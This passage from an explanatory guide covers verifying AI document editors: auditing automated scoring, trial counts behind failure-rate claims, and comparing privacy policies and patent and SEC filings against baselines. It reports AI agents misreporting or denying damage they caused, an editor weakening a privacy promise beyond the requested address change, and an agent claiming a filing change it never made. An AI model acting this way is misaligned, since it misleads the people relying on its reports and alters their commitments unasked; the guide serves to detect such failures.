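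Automatic scoring also needs checking. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, software flagged 49 reports for missing or denying the damage, but the researchers read them and found that 23 were accurate. A person should read every failure the software flags and a sample of the passes.

### How many trials a claim needs

A vendor may say that its AI editor leaves a change out of its report less than 1 percent of the time. Suppose a tester runs *n* independent edits and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

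(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Edits with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So the vendor needs about 300 edits without a failure to support its claim. With one failure in 300, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 percent.

The edits must also be independent, and edits to the same contract often aren't. In DELEGATE-52, most of the damage came from a minority of large failures. If a tester makes ten edits in each of 30 contracts, and failures tend to occur together in the same draft, the test may give little more information than 30 independent trials. Testing 300 different contracts with one edit each would be better, though more expensive.

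Even a 1 percent failure rate per edit may be too high. If a contract needs 40 edits and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. This is a good reason to keep running the comparison on every draft even after the AI editor passes its test.

The result applies only to the model and settings tested. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the same faulty function, and among the models that repaired it every time, the typical repair inserted between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model. The newest models did not always make the smallest repairs. A business should repeat the test when its supplier changes the model, and should use contracts of the same length as those it signs.

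### Policies and official filings

For a published policy, the baseline is the version customers last accepted, not the latest internal draft. Suppose the bakery asks an AI editor to update the postal address in its privacy policy. The editor also changes "We do not share your data" to "We do not generally share your data". A comparison with the live policy would show both edits, and the bakery should restore the old promise before publishing.

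If the bakery does want the weaker promise, it can copy the old and new sentences from the comparison into its notice to customers. It should then compare the approved text with the page customers see, because a website editor, human or AI, may change the text while posting it. Any translation is also worth checking against the approved text, though a bilingual person will have to do this.

Official filings usually have their own rules about which earlier version to compare against and how to mark changes. For an ordinary patent amendment, software should compare each claim with its immediate prior version and use the result to choose the status label. It should use "previously presented" only if it finds no difference. If an AI model writes the labels from memory, the filing could contain a false statement to the patent office. For an amended SEC registration statement, the software can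 place the required tags around every paragraph in which the comparison finds a change. A deleted paragraph leaves nothing to tag, so the covering letter should mention it.

The lawyer should check the covering letter separately against the final filing. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent no credit for a change that it described in its reply to the SEC but did not make in the filing. In one case, an agent corrected the payment amounts in a filing, but its reply omitted the company's reasons for withholding its exact royalty rates, even though the agent had been given those reasons. A lawyer can catch both kinds of mistake by finding the passage that supports each statement in the letter, and then the answer to each of the regulator's questions. She should do this before approving the filing, because a later correction may require another amendment.
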